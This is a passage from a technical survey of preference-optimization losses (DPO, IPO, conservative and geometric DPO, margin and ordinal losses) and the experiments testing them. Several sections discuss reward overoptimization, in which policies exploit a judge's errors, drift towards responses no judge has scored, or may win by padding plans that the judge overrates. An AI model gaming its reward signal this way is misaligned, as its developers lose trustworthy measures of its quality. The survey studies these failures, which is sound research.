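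Azar and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model gives some protection. Its ideal rewards are also infinite under hard labels, but developers regularize it and stop training early, so the actual rewards stay moderate and the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model. If they are right, hard labels should do more harm in DPO than in reinforcement learning with a reward model, but they report no experiment on language models to test this.

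### A finite target for the gap

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how DPO weights preference probabilities. Their general objective is to maximize the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence, where $p$ is the probability that a response beats an alternative and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, DPO corresponds to $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to $\Psi(p)$, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3.

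Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses $\Psi(p) = p$ instead, so that no win can be worth more than 1. Each labelled pair enters the loss in both orders. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is $1/\tau$, and with the loser first it is 0. The best compromise is halfway, which gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the target is 5, which multiplies the winner's odds by about 148. At $\tau = 1$, the target is 0.5, which multiplies them by about 1.65. If the reference policy chooses evenly between two responses and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.993 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. At DPO's optimum, that probability is 1 in both cases.

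Azar and colleagues checked this on toy problems with three possible responses and no language model. In one, response A beat B and C, and B beat C, with one comparison per pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large.

IPO bounds the gap but doesn't recover the score margin. With thresholded labels, a pair that scored 7.1 and 7.0 gets the same target as a pair that scored 9 and 1, so at $\tau = 0.1$ training still pushes toward multiplying the odds by 148 for a near-tie. Sampling labels repeatedly would correct this. If the first response wins with probability $p$, the squared loss is lowest at $h = (2p-1)/(2\tau)$. For $p = 0.525$, this is 0.25, which multiplies the odds by 1.28. Developers can get the same effect from a single soft label.

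The newer *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) also bounds the gap, normalizing rewards to keep it between −1 and 1. It chooses the target from the gaps measured at the start of training.

### One family of losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) differ only in the function they apply to the reward gap $g = \beta h$. In this notation, IPO's $\beta$ equals $2\tau$.

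| Method | Loss | Effect of a training step on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-g})$ | Always widens it, but ever more weakly |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1-g)$ | Widens it up to 1, then leaves it alone |
| IPO | $(g-1)^2$ | Widens it up to 1, narrows it beyond 1 |

Near $g = 0$, where training starts, all smooth losses of this kind behave like IPO's loss with a different strength of regularization. The strength depends on the ratio of the loss's second derivative to its first, which is half as large for DPO as for IPO, so DPO with a given $\beta$ starts out like IPO with half that $\beta$. Their behavior differs in kind only at larger gaps.

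Real training also stops before the gap becomes infinite, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to $h$ has size $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$. Suppose that updates stop mattering once this falls below some tolerance $\varepsilon$, because of noise, a shrinking learning rate or the end of the run. The gap then stops at

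$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)$$

If $\beta$ is below $2\varepsilon$, the policy never leaves its starting point. The gap is widest at $\beta \approx 4.6\varepsilon$ and shrinks at larger values. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the final KL divergence was 0.83 nats per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. When $\beta$ was below 0.002, the model barely moved. These runs used plain gradient descent; the adaptive optimizers common in practice partly hide the effect.

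Training therefore pushes the reward gap toward infinity, and the stopping point determines how far the policy moves. The training loss is a poor guide to how far it has moved. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold.

### One comparison, an infinite reward

Reward models have the same problem when the data cover some responses much better than others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once, with winners sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The first response beats the second about 731 times, which gives an accurate reward gap of about 1. The single comparison between the first and third gives an infinite estimated gap in favor of whichever response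 wins. The third wins with probability 0.27, and a policy that maximizes the estimated reward will then always choose it, even though its true reward is 0.

The policy chooses wrongly in this example only if a label is wrong. If the labels came from thresholding the true rewards, the first response would win every comparison, and the policy would choose it even though both its leads would be infinite. The unbounded loss turns a single wrong label, whether from sampling or from the judge, into extreme confidence.

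Iterative Data Smoothing tries to limit this by letting the reward model gradually revise its own labels:

1. Start with the hard labels, so each recorded winner has a label $y = 1$.
2. Update the reward model on the current labels.
3. Compute the model's own probability $\hat p$ that the recorded winner is better, and replace the label with $(1-\gamma)y + \gamma\hat p$.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new labels.

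The rate $\gamma$ sets how quickly labels change. Zhu and colleagues used 0.7 for language models. At that rate, if the model gives a recorded winner a probability of 0.6 after the first pass, the label falls from 1 to $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$. From the second pass on, the model trains on soft labels.

The method depends on the model learning the reward gap of a frequent comparison before its label has changed much. If a comparison is rare, the model's prediction is still near one half when the label is updated, so the label moves towards one half and the reward gap stays small. Preference datasets usually contain each pair once, so in practice a "frequent" comparison must mean many similar pairs with consistent labels.

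The timing matters because the procedure has no useful end state. Zhu and colleagues prove that if it runs until nothing changes, every label becomes one half and all responses get the same reward. They also designed a version that weights each pair by the model's confidence and can end at the true rewards, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments.

In their main test, Zhu and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality and relabelled a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness with it. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the loss on test data started to rise after one or two passes, while with smoothing it kept falling until it levelled off. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model.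 The gold reward, which is the score from the 6-billion-parameter model, began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models but continued to rise with the smoothed ones.

Zhu and colleagues took each reward model from the point where its validation loss was lowest, so early stopping alone does not explain the difference. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods produced reward models with similar accuracy, but the policies' gold rewards differed substantially. This is direct evidence that softening hard labels can reduce overoptimization, at least with small models and a judge whose labels are right on average. Zhu and colleagues attribute overoptimization to random variation in the labels and say that bias may also contribute. Their method cannot recognize an error that the judge makes consistently, because many similar pairs would be mislabeled in the same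 way.

### How much the unbounded loss explains

If the lack of a limit on the reward gap were the main cause of overoptimization, losses with a finite target should largely avoid it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC on 92,000 pairs of summaries with hard labels. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of $\beta$ to vary the KL divergence.

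No gold model labelled the data, so the researchers replaced the gold reward with a win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the dataset's. Each estimate came from 256 prompts, which implies a standard error of about three percentage points when the win rate is near 50%. GPT-4 is a fallible judge, though it played no part in the training.

All three losses showed overoptimization, with win rates rising and then falling as KL divergence grew. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as Gao's curve. With weak regularization, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest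 models began to deteriorate almost immediately under every loss.

IPO did better than DPO and SLiC. It usually ended with a lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization. SLiC performed about as badly as DPO even though its loss stops widening the gap once it reaches 1, so a finite target is not enough by itself to prevent overoptimization. IPO's advantage may come from narrowing gaps that exceed its target, or from stronger regularization.

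Tang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters as the gold standard for summaries and trained policies with several losses over a wide range of $\beta$. When they pooled the results, the losses had similar curves of win rate against KL divergence, with peaks of similar height at similar distances. IPO's squared loss performed best at $\beta \approx 1$, and most of the others at around 10. Much of IPO's apparent advantage at a fixed $\beta$ could therefore disappear if developers tuned $\beta$ separately for each method.

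Rafailov and colleagues propose a cause that applies to both bounded and unbounded losses. The loss depends on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, but not on their sum. Suppose a reference policy gives the winner 0.4, the loser 0.4 and a third response, absent from the data, 0.2. IPO at $\tau = 0.1$ reaches its target if the winner moves to 0.00148, the loser to 0.00001 and the third response to 0.99851. The winner's odds against the loser are 148 to 1, as intended, but the policy almost always gives an answer that no judge has scored. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique best policy excludes this case by assuming that the data cover every response the policy can give.

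To test whether training moves in this direction, Rafailov and colleagues built a small artificial task with one preference pair and a few possible action sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and often lowered the probability of the preferred sequence. This differs from reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that DPO does not use a reward model to evaluate new responses during training. A model trained with DPO can learn the judge's errors from the labels and can drift into unfamiliar responses, but it is not rewarded for finding new errors.

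A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), kept the loss function but changed how training handles this drift. The implicit regularization in these losses matches a KL penalty only if the responses come from the current policy. In ordinary DPO they come from an older one, so the match gets worse as training proceeds. The paper's method multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the two responses' joint probability under the current policy to their joint probability under the reference policy, with a cap to prevent extreme weights. Pairs that the policy would no longer produce then have little influence.

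The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on summaries labelled by a gold reward model. At $\beta = 0.01$, ordinary DPO and versions with a length penalty or an extra imitation loss peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Neither χPO, which adds a stronger penalty than KL divergence, nor the reweighted version of DPO overoptimized. On a separate dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted model's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO.

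The reweighted method keeps the logistic loss and the hard labels, so the reward gap on each pair still has no finite target. It avoids the decline because the weights shrink as the policy moves away from the data. Nguyen and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping. Overoptimization can therefore be avoided even with an unbounded loss, as long as something else limits how far the policy moves.

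## Training on soft preference labels

A soft label $p$ gives the reward gap a finite target, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Most judges can supply such labels with little extra computation, so developers could train on a judge's confidence instead of its binary verdict.

### Getting a probability from a judge

The simplest soft label is a share of votes. If seven of ten raters prefer response A, its label is 0.7. Developers can also collect votes by asking a judge model the same question several times. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini ten times about each of 9,500 pairs. Ten votes cost ten times as much as one and still give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.14 when the true share is 0.7.

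A language model's token probabilities give an estimate much more cheaply. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, showed a model two responses marked (A) and (B), asked which was less harmful, and used the probabilities of the two answers as the label. Judges often favour a response because of its position, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged:

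$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{``1''} \mid \text{A shown first}) + P(\text{``2''} \mid \text{B shown first})\Big]$$

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the label is the average, 0.75. A judge that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first produces a label of 0.5, so position bias alone results in a tie instead of a win. For judges that return only verdicts, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a coarser version that adds up the verdicts from both orders and discards pairs where they cancel out.

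Developers can put a reward model's score margin into the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the Moon judge's scores of 7 and 5 into a label of 0.88. The label depends on the scoring scale. If the same judge scored from 0 to 100, the margin would be 20 rather than 2, and the label would be $\sigma(20)$, which is practically 1. Developers therefore have to choose how to scale the margin, as Liu and colleagues did when they divided their oracle's margins by 20/3.

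When a judge reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually states which response is better, so the probability of the final answer is close to 0 or 1 even when the choice was difficult. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping the labels, moving any outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped slightly and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 helped more. Without clamping, the trained models gave more extreme responses.

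Clamping to 0.4–0.6 turns nearly all of these labels into one of two values, so they carry little more information than binary labels. The improvement therefore probably came from the milder target, a reward gap of at most 0.41. For judges that answered without reasoning first, Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave "much better results than hard labels". They list soft labels among several changes that improved responses after they saw over-trained models scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They judged these improvements by reading samples and did not report the effect of the labels separately.

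### What each loss does with a label of 0.75

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, applies the usual loss to both possible verdicts and weights them by the label. With $g = \beta h$ as the reward gap and $h$ as the log-ratio gap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[p\log\sigma(g) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)\big]$$

A finite optimum can be very far from the starting model. For a label of 0.75, the best reward gap is $g = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio gap $h = g/\beta$ is about 11, so the policy's odds of giving the winner rather than the loser grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A label of 0.95 raises the factor to $19^{10}$, about six trillion.

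This shift is optimal under the KL-penalized objective when the reward gap is $\ln 3$ and $\beta$ is 0.1. With soft labels, $\beta$ controls the optimum again. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a label of 0.75 multiplies the odds by only 9.

Conservative IPO sets IPO's target directly from the label, with the same effect as averaging many sampled labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cIPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

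At $\tau = 0.1$, a label of 0.75 gives a target of 2.5, which multiplies the odds by about 12, compared with 148 for a hard label.

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the label differently. They replace the winner's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_w)^{p}\,\pi(y_l)^{1-p}$, and the loser's with the mirror image, $\pi(y_w)^{1-p}\,\pi(y_l)^{p}$. Taking logarithms and subtracting leaves $(2p-1)\big[\log\pi(y_w) - \log\pi(y_l)\big]$. The same happens for the reference policy, so the whole change amounts to multiplying the reward gap by $2p-1$:

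$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,g\big)\big]$$

For an exact tie, $2p-1$ is zero and the pair has no effect on training. For any label above one half, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so geometric DPO has no finite optimum, like DPO with hard labels.

The three losses push the same two log-probabilities apart and differ only in a scaling factor. The table gives this factor for a label of 0.75 at three reward gaps. A negative factor means training narrows the gap.

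| Loss | Scaling factor | Gap 0 | Gap 1.1 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (label rounded to 1) | $1-\sigma(g)$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | $p-\sigma(g)$ | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Geometric DPO | $(2p-1)\big(1-\sigma((2p-1)g)\big)$ | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Conservative and geometric DPO both start by pushing the gap up half as hard as DPO does. Conservative DPO stops pushing at a gap of 1.1 and pushes larger gaps back down. Geometric DPO keeps widening the gap, and at a gap of 3 it pushes almost twice as hard as DPO, because shrinking the gap inside $\sigma$ also makes the loss flatten out at a larger gap. If training took small steps on this one pair at the same $\beta$, the geometric gap would at first be smaller than DPO's and would overtake it at about 2.7.

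Geometric averaging therefore slows the early growth of the gap but does not cap it. In an appendix, Furuta and colleagues derive a better performance guarantee for geometric DPO than for DPO, but they assume that the geometric gap is $2p-1$ times DPO's. The loss does not ensure this, and with long training the geometric gap can exceed DPO's.

The losses also treat near-ties differently. If training on other pairs has widened the gap on a near-tie, conservative DPO pulls it back towards the label, while geometric DPO gives the pair almost no weight and leaves the gap as it is. Furuta and colleagues regard the pull as unnecessary, since either response would be fine. But it is also the only mechanism in these three losses that corrects a preference stronger than the judge's.

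### Win rates with PaLM 2

Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the much larger PaLM 2-L. They took soft labels from PaLM 2-L's token probabilities, averaged over both orders of the two responses, and rounded those same probabilities to get binary labels for the hard-label runs.

Most labels for the original pairs in two public datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of helpful dialogues, were either below 0.55 or above 0.95. To get more labels in between, the researchers paired each dataset's preferred responses with ones written by PaLM 2-L. They did this for the summaries (about 93,000 pairs), the helpful dialogues (44,000) and a set of dialogues about harmful requests (42,000). They also paired human-written plans for everyday goals, such as seeing a movie, with plans by PaLM 2-L (60,000). A "skewed" version of the plan data left out pairs labeled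 0.8 or above, and a "stairs" version kept pairs labeled from 0.65 to 0.9, with fewer pairs at each higher level.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's response to one PaLM 2-L wrote. Geometric IPO multiplies IPO's squared loss by $(2p-1)^2$ and leaves its target unchanged.

| Dataset | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO | IPO | Conservative IPO | Geometric IPO |
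|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 21.9 |
| Helpful | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Harmless | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 87.2 |
| Plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 56.2 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Plans, skewed | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Plans, stairs | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 58.4 | 56.1 | 61.0 |

Geometric averaging beat the alternatives on every dataset, though it led hard-label DPO by only two or three points. Conservative DPO did worse than hard-label DPO on five of the six datasets, trailing by 16 points on the skewed plans. Whether soft labels helped therefore depended on how the loss used them. The ranking was the same on the three plan datasets when the researchers trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. But when they trained on helpful and harmless dialogues together, where the two sets of preferences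 sometimes conflict, conservative DPO beat hard-label DPO by one to two points, and geometric DPO beat both.

The researchers ran each setting only once, so their significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for geometric DPO on dialogues and plans, and to 0.1 for hard-label and conservative DPO. This was fair to hard-label DPO at least on the plan data, where a sweep showed that it did best at 0.1 and geometric DPO did best at 0.3. They report no such sweep for conservative DPO.

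### Why conservative DPO fell behind

Furuta and colleagues built a toy problem to explain the weak results of conservative DPO. It has 100 possible actions and a reward that changes linearly from the first action to the last. They drew 500,000 training examples, clustered around the 20th and 70th actions, and labelled pairs of them with Bradley-Terry probabilities. They used each loss to learn a reward $r$, then obtained the policy by multiplying the data distribution by $e^{r}$ and rescaling.

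Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy's most likely action was in the low-reward cluster because the data contained so many examples there. Furuta and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. Accurate preference probabilities may not produce good text when a model always picks its most probable next token, as the models did in these experiments. DPO and geometric DPO shifted probability to the high-reward actions.

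However, conservative DPO did recover the reward in this example, and its policy was the correct solution for a KL penalty that was too strong for the purpose. A smaller KL coefficient would also have moved the policy to the better actions. Exaggerating the labels could only help here because they came from the true reward. When a judge overrates some responses, the same exaggeration moves the policy further towards those responses.

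### Do smaller gaps mean less overoptimization?

Furuta and colleagues say that soft labels mitigate overoptimization, based mainly on curves recorded during training. DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses and kept widening the reward gap. Conservative DPO was more restrained, and geometric DPO widened the gap only modestly. These curves show the policy's probabilities, not the quality of its responses. Despite its restraint, conservative DPO usually had the lowest win rates of the three in the same experiments, so a small gap was not a sign of better responses.

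In a more informative test, the researchers measured how often each policy's implicit reward agreed with PaLM 2-L about which of two plans was better. Hard-label DPO agreed 94.0% of the time when the pairs resembled its training data, but only 61.6% when they included plans by GPT-4 and 66.3% when they included plans by GPT-3.5. Conservative DPO had the highest average accuracy, and geometric DPO lost less accuracy on the unfamiliar plans than hard-label DPO did. This is some evidence that hard labels make the learned reward less reliable on unfamiliar responses, where exploitation tends to start. But the test counted agreement with PaLM 2-L as correct even where PaLM 2-L was wrong.

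That problem affects the win rates as well. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels and the ratings used to choose a checkpoint, and it also judged the final comparisons. If it overrates long plans, a policy that learned to write longer plans would win more often without being better. The paper's sample outputs include a possible example. For the goal "accept survey hit", conservative DPO wrote 6 steps, hard-label DPO 8 and geometric DPO 11, the same order as their win rates. Two sample goals per method are weak evidence, and the IPO variants show no consistent order, but the evaluation could not have distinguished padding from improvement.

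Furuta and colleagues compared the judge's preferences with people's on 861 pairs of plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, and found 81.3% agreement. Neither model had been trained against this judge in the experiment, so the figure may not apply to the policies that were trained against it.

Their online experiment is closer to a real test. The policy wrote two new plans for each goal, and the label came either from a separate reward model, also based on PaLM 2-XS, or from the policy's own implicit reward. Geometric DPO did best with both. When the policy labelled its own plans, DPO's performance deteriorated if the labels were rounded, probably because of a feedback loop. If the policy gives one plan a 51% chance of being better, rounding turns this into certainty, training widens the gap between the two plans' implicit rewards, and the policy then gives more extreme probabilities for similar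 pairs. Geometric averaging gives such a pair a weight of only 0.02. With conservative DPO, the policy would learn nothing from its own labels, because $p$ equals $\sigma(g)$ and the scaling factor is zero.

In the self-labelling runs, different models supplied the training signal and evaluated the policy, so exploiting the signal could lower the win rate, as it apparently did with binary labels. The result comes from one dataset, and a policy grading itself is a much weaker judge than developers would normally use.

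### Evaluation by a separate judge

Some newer work uses one model to label the data and a different one to evaluate the result. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) trains a small model, with 125 or 500 million parameters, on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and uses it to label the rest. The method keeps the hard label but multiplies each pair's loss by $2p-1$, where $p$ comes from the small model's score margin. A separate pretrained reward model is then used to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model before preference training.

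By this measure, confidence weighting beat an earlier method that used a small model's verdicts at full weight. Part of the gain may have come from the labelling model, which the earlier method trained differently. A second result avoids this problem. With one labelling model and hard labels throughout, training on only the most confident 30% of pairs worked better than training on all of them. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once and compared only finished models, so the results do not show whether quality peaked and then fell during training.

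Multiplying the loss by $2p-1$ does not give the reward gap a finite target, so a finite target cannot explain this gain. Giving uncertain pairs less influence seems to help on its own and may also explain geometric DPO's small lead. The clamping results in *Constitutional AI* suggest that milder targets have a separate benefit, though the evidence for this is much weaker.

Kim and colleagues' results show that a training method's measured benefit can depend on the evaluator. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on soft labels from a reward model called Eurus, using a variant of DPO that allows for errors in the labels. With no noise added, the variant's best setting raised the win rate from 29.8% to 32.6% when a reward model scored the responses. When GPT-4o-mini compared the responses, the variant scored 43.2% and DPO 43.8%. The DPO baseline's loss, as they write it, also uses the preference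 probabilities, so the experiment did not compare soft labels with hard ones.

Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained with soft AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time. The figure for a model trained on human labels was 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This shows that soft labels from a judge can produce good models, but Lee and colleagues did not train a comparison model on hard labels from the same judgments.

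No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained one policy on a fallible judge's soft labels and another on the same labels rounded, then tracked a separate gold reward as the KL divergence grew. The nearest evidence is still a 2024 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which gradually softening the labels kept the gold reward rising, but those labels were used to train a reward model rather than to train a policy with DPO.

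Existing experimental setups could be adapted to test soft labels. Nguyen and colleagues built a gold reward model from Llama 3.1 8B that agreed with 75.2% of held-out preference labels, and used it to measure overoptimization in DPO with hard labels. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also separates the judge from the gold standard. A fixed gold evaluator labels pairs of human-written stories, and proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learn from those labels. A policy then writes new stories and trains on the proxies' verdicts about them. Replacing those verdicts with the proxies' averaged token probabilities would give the missing comparison between hard and soft labels.

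## Score margins and preference strengths in the loss

When a judge scores two responses 9 and 3, developers know the size of the difference as well as which response won, and they can put that size into the loss in at least five ways. In the formulas below, $g$ is the reward gap between the higher-rated response and the other one. For a reward model, this is the difference between its two scores, and in DPO it is $\beta h$. $s$ is the judge's score margin. Some datasets record a strength level $k$ instead, such as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

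### Five losses and two pairs

Meta's developers added a margin to the logistic loss when they trained a reward model for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of open language models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(g - m_k)$$

The margin $m_k$ depended on how strongly human raters preferred the winner. In the larger of two versions, it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, training pushes to widen a gap $g$ of 3 as strongly as the ordinary loss does for a gap of 0. The loss keeps falling as $g$ grows, so training continues to widen the gap even after it exceeds the margin.

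Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -k\log\sigma(g)$$

Multiplying the loss on a "much better" pair by three has the same effect as including that pair in the dataset three times. It changes how much the pair counts, but the loss still has no minimum at any finite score margin.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), turn the score margin into a target probability:

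$$p = \sigma(\gamma s), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$$

This is the loss of conservative DPO with a label computed from the margin, and it also works for reward models. The loss is lowest when $g = \gamma s$. The constant $\gamma$ converts points on the judge's scale into units of reward, and Kim, Seo and colleagues tuned it on validation accuracy.

A drawback of these methods is that developers must choose the margins, weights or scale themselves. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn the values from data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ divide the possible reward gaps into bins. A gap between $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ corresponds to "slightly better", and one above $\zeta_3$ to "much better". Training adjusts the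 thresholds and the rewards together to make the recorded levels probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinal}} = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - g) - \sigma(\zeta_k - g)\big]$$

For a middle level, this loss is lowest when $g$ is halfway between the level's two thresholds. The top level has no upper threshold, so its loss reduces to $-\log\sigma(g-\zeta_3)$, which is the *Llama 2* loss with a learned margin.

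The fifth method does without preference probabilities. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, fit the policy's reward gap directly to a reward model's score margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = (g - s)^2$$

The table shows all five losses for a strongly preferred pair, with scores of 9 and 3, and a near-tie, with scores of 7.1 and 7.0. In this example, the dataset labels the pairs "much better" and "slightly better" respectively, $\gamma = 1$, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The initial push is the size of the loss's slope at a gap of zero.

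| Loss | Best gap, strong pair | Best gap, near-tie | Initial push, strong pair | Initial push, near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | No limit | No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Added margin (3 and 1) | No limit | No limit | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Strength weight (3 and 1) | No limit | No limit | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Matched probability | 6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Ordinal regression | No limit | 1 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
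| Regression on the margin | 6 | 0.1 | 12 | 0.2 |

The added margin pushes the two scores in the near-tie apart more strongly than the ordinary loss does, unless the dataset has a weaker preference level with a margin of zero. Matching and regression have the same best score gaps, but the slope of the matching loss never exceeds 1, while the slope of regression's squared loss grows in proportion to the error.

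Ordinal regression needs an extra penalty to control the scale of its rewards and thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right bin, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. They therefore penalize large thresholds. This doesn't cap the reward gap for pairs at the top level, because their loss keeps falling as the gap grows even when the thresholds are fixed, but it did stabilize training in practice. Rewards kept growing without the penalty, but with it, rewards on evaluation data levelled off at roughly 0 to 2 for preferred responses and −1 to −2 for the others.

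### Accuracy of the reward models

Most of the evidence for these losses concerns how well reward models rank fixed pairs of responses. In the *Llama 2* experiments, average accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. With large margins, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on "negligibly better" pairs. Margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and the effect was stronger with larger margins. The developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes and recommended more work on calibration.

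Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate how strongly they preferred one response to the other in most pairs. Agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair and removed pairs with widely spread ratings or an average that rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained with a loss weighted by preference strength scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for models trained with either the ordinary loss or an added margin. A model that predicted each response's helpfulness rating did about as well, at 93.0%.

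Other results do not consistently favor one loss. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that the ordinary logistic loss gave its reward models the best overall balance across RewardBench's categories. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that margins that adapt to the reward model's confidence improve accuracy without requiring humans to rate preference strength.

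Afsharrad and colleagues compared the losses on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2, the added margin scored 4.5 percentage points higher than strength weights on RewardBench with Llama, but 5.1 points lower with Mistral. Ordinal regression with symmetric thresholds, where "much worse" mirrors "much better", had the highest average in 7 of 12 comparisons across two benchmarks. The experiments used a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

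Ordinal regression also predicts the strength of a preference. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the Llama model chose the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were only 29.7% and 72.5%. About 55% of HelpSteer2 preferences are ties or slight preferences, according to Wang and colleagues, so always guessing a tie would come within one level more than half the time, which is clearly worse than the learned model. Fitting thresholds to reward models that were already trained also worked worse, with at most 48.7% of predictions within one level.

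When the ordinary reward model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 3.83 units of reward on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. However, these averages are not directly comparable because the two models do not share a scale. Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by ten would cut its average error by 90% without changing any rankings, and the penalty on thresholds also shrinks rewards. The ordinal model also made fewer errors, 282 compared with 433, and this count does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

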